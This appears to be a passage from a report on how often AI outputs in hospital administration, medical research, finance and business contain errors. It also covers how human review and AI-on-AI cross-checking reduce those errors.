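Most measured results come from past records or benchmarks, and few from systems in daily use. One exception is a pilot described in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital administration. The review reports that of 356 automatically drafted clinical notes, 18% had omissions, 11.5% had invented content, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. Accepting these notes unread would exceed even the example's 5% limit, and an error that causes serious harm costs far more than $100.

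When reviewers can't read everything, how they choose cases affects how many errors remain. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a model divided cancer patients' records into successive courses of treatment. To bring the remaining error down to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of patients if they picked them at random, 62% if they started with the model's least confident answers, and 45% if they used the study's own selection method. The study counted the clinicians' decisions as correct when calculating these figures.

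In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had two recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, extract 384 pieces of data from eight studies of knee surgery. The models still made many of the same mistakes. Each failed to give a fully correct answer on about 15% of the items. If those failures were independent, both models would have failed on 8 or 9 items, but both failed on 45, which implies an error correlation of about 0.75. Many of the failures were minor omissions, such as a missing percentage. The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of items, but the counts in its own table give 88.3%. The model calls cost $3.22 in total, so almost any human checking would cost more.

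Models can also disagree when their answers are correct. In *From API to Action*, four models extracted data from clinical trials and agreed less than half the time on which part of the body a treatment targeted. They had often described the same thing in different words, and their average accuracy on that item was still at least 93.7%.

In finance, *Pinocchio* (2026) sorted benchmark answers into three tiers so that analysts could skip reviewing the most reliable ones. The top tier held 30% of the answers, and 27 of its 571 answers (4.7%) were wrong. That is just under the example's 5% limit, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be above 6%. The study did not measure review costs or how well analysts performed.

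*FormaFin* (2026) used a stronger check for questions about the limits that loan contracts place on borrowers. A small model turned each clause into a formula, and the system accepted another model's answer only if it matched the formula's result. One model answered 24.1% of questions correctly, yet 99.0% of its accepted answers were correct. Passing the check must have multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 300, compared with 9.5 for the checker in the earlier example. This result also comes from a benchmark, and the method depends on clauses that a formula can express.

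No measured deployment of these checks in legal practice appears to have been published.

### Businesses that check AI with AI

Many companies have adopted AI faster than they have learned to check it. In November 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. Of these leaders, 81% used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. As a result, 36% reported delayed decisions, 35% customer complaints and 26% financial losses. Some leaders now use one AI to fact-check another, which is inexpensive but can miss errors that the two systems share.

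Compliance teams that do not check AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as those that do (Hodge, 2026, *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*). The missing checks may not have caused the fines, since a team that skips them may be careless in other ways too.
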